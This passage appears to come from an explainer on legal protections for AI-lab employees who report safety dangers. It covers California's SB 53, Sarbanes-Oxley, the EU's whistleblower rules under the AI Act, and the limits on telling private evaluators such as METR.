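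If employees are protected only when they suspect a violation of law, they can be left unprotected when they report a serious danger that no law forbids. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by barring developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects them when they report violations of SB 53 itself. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who reports a smaller danger may not be protected.

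SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule is useful when an employee raised a safety concern and may also have broken company policy.

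The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, the Act might protect an employee who reasonably believes the company is defrauding investors with a false safety claim and reports it.

The European Union's whistleblower rules now cover violations of the AI Act. People who learn about a violation through their work can report it inside the company or directly to the authorities. The rules also protect some people who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A whistleblower who meets the conditions can reveal a trade secret if necessary to expose the violation. It is less clear how much these rules would help a researcher dismissed in San Francisco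 under American law.

These laws generally don't protect an employee who gives a trade secret to a private evaluator such as METR, because METR is not a government authority and a confidential conversation with its staff is not a disclosure to the public. US trade secret law might cover an employee who uses the evaluator to pass a report to the government, but otherwise employees mostly have to rely on the developer's permission. Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but he and OpenAI appear to disagree about which channels he could use, and perhaps about what he could say.

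Developers can give this permission in advance, as Anthropic has for METR, but Anthropic's permission doesn't cover model architecture, the subject of the suspected leak at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who thought a new architecture was making the company's monitors useless could lawfully give the details to California's attorney general if the danger met SB 53's conditions. The employee would still need Anthropic's permission to tell METR, whose researchers would probably understand the details better. Legislators could fix this by also letting employees tell qualified evaluators in confidence.
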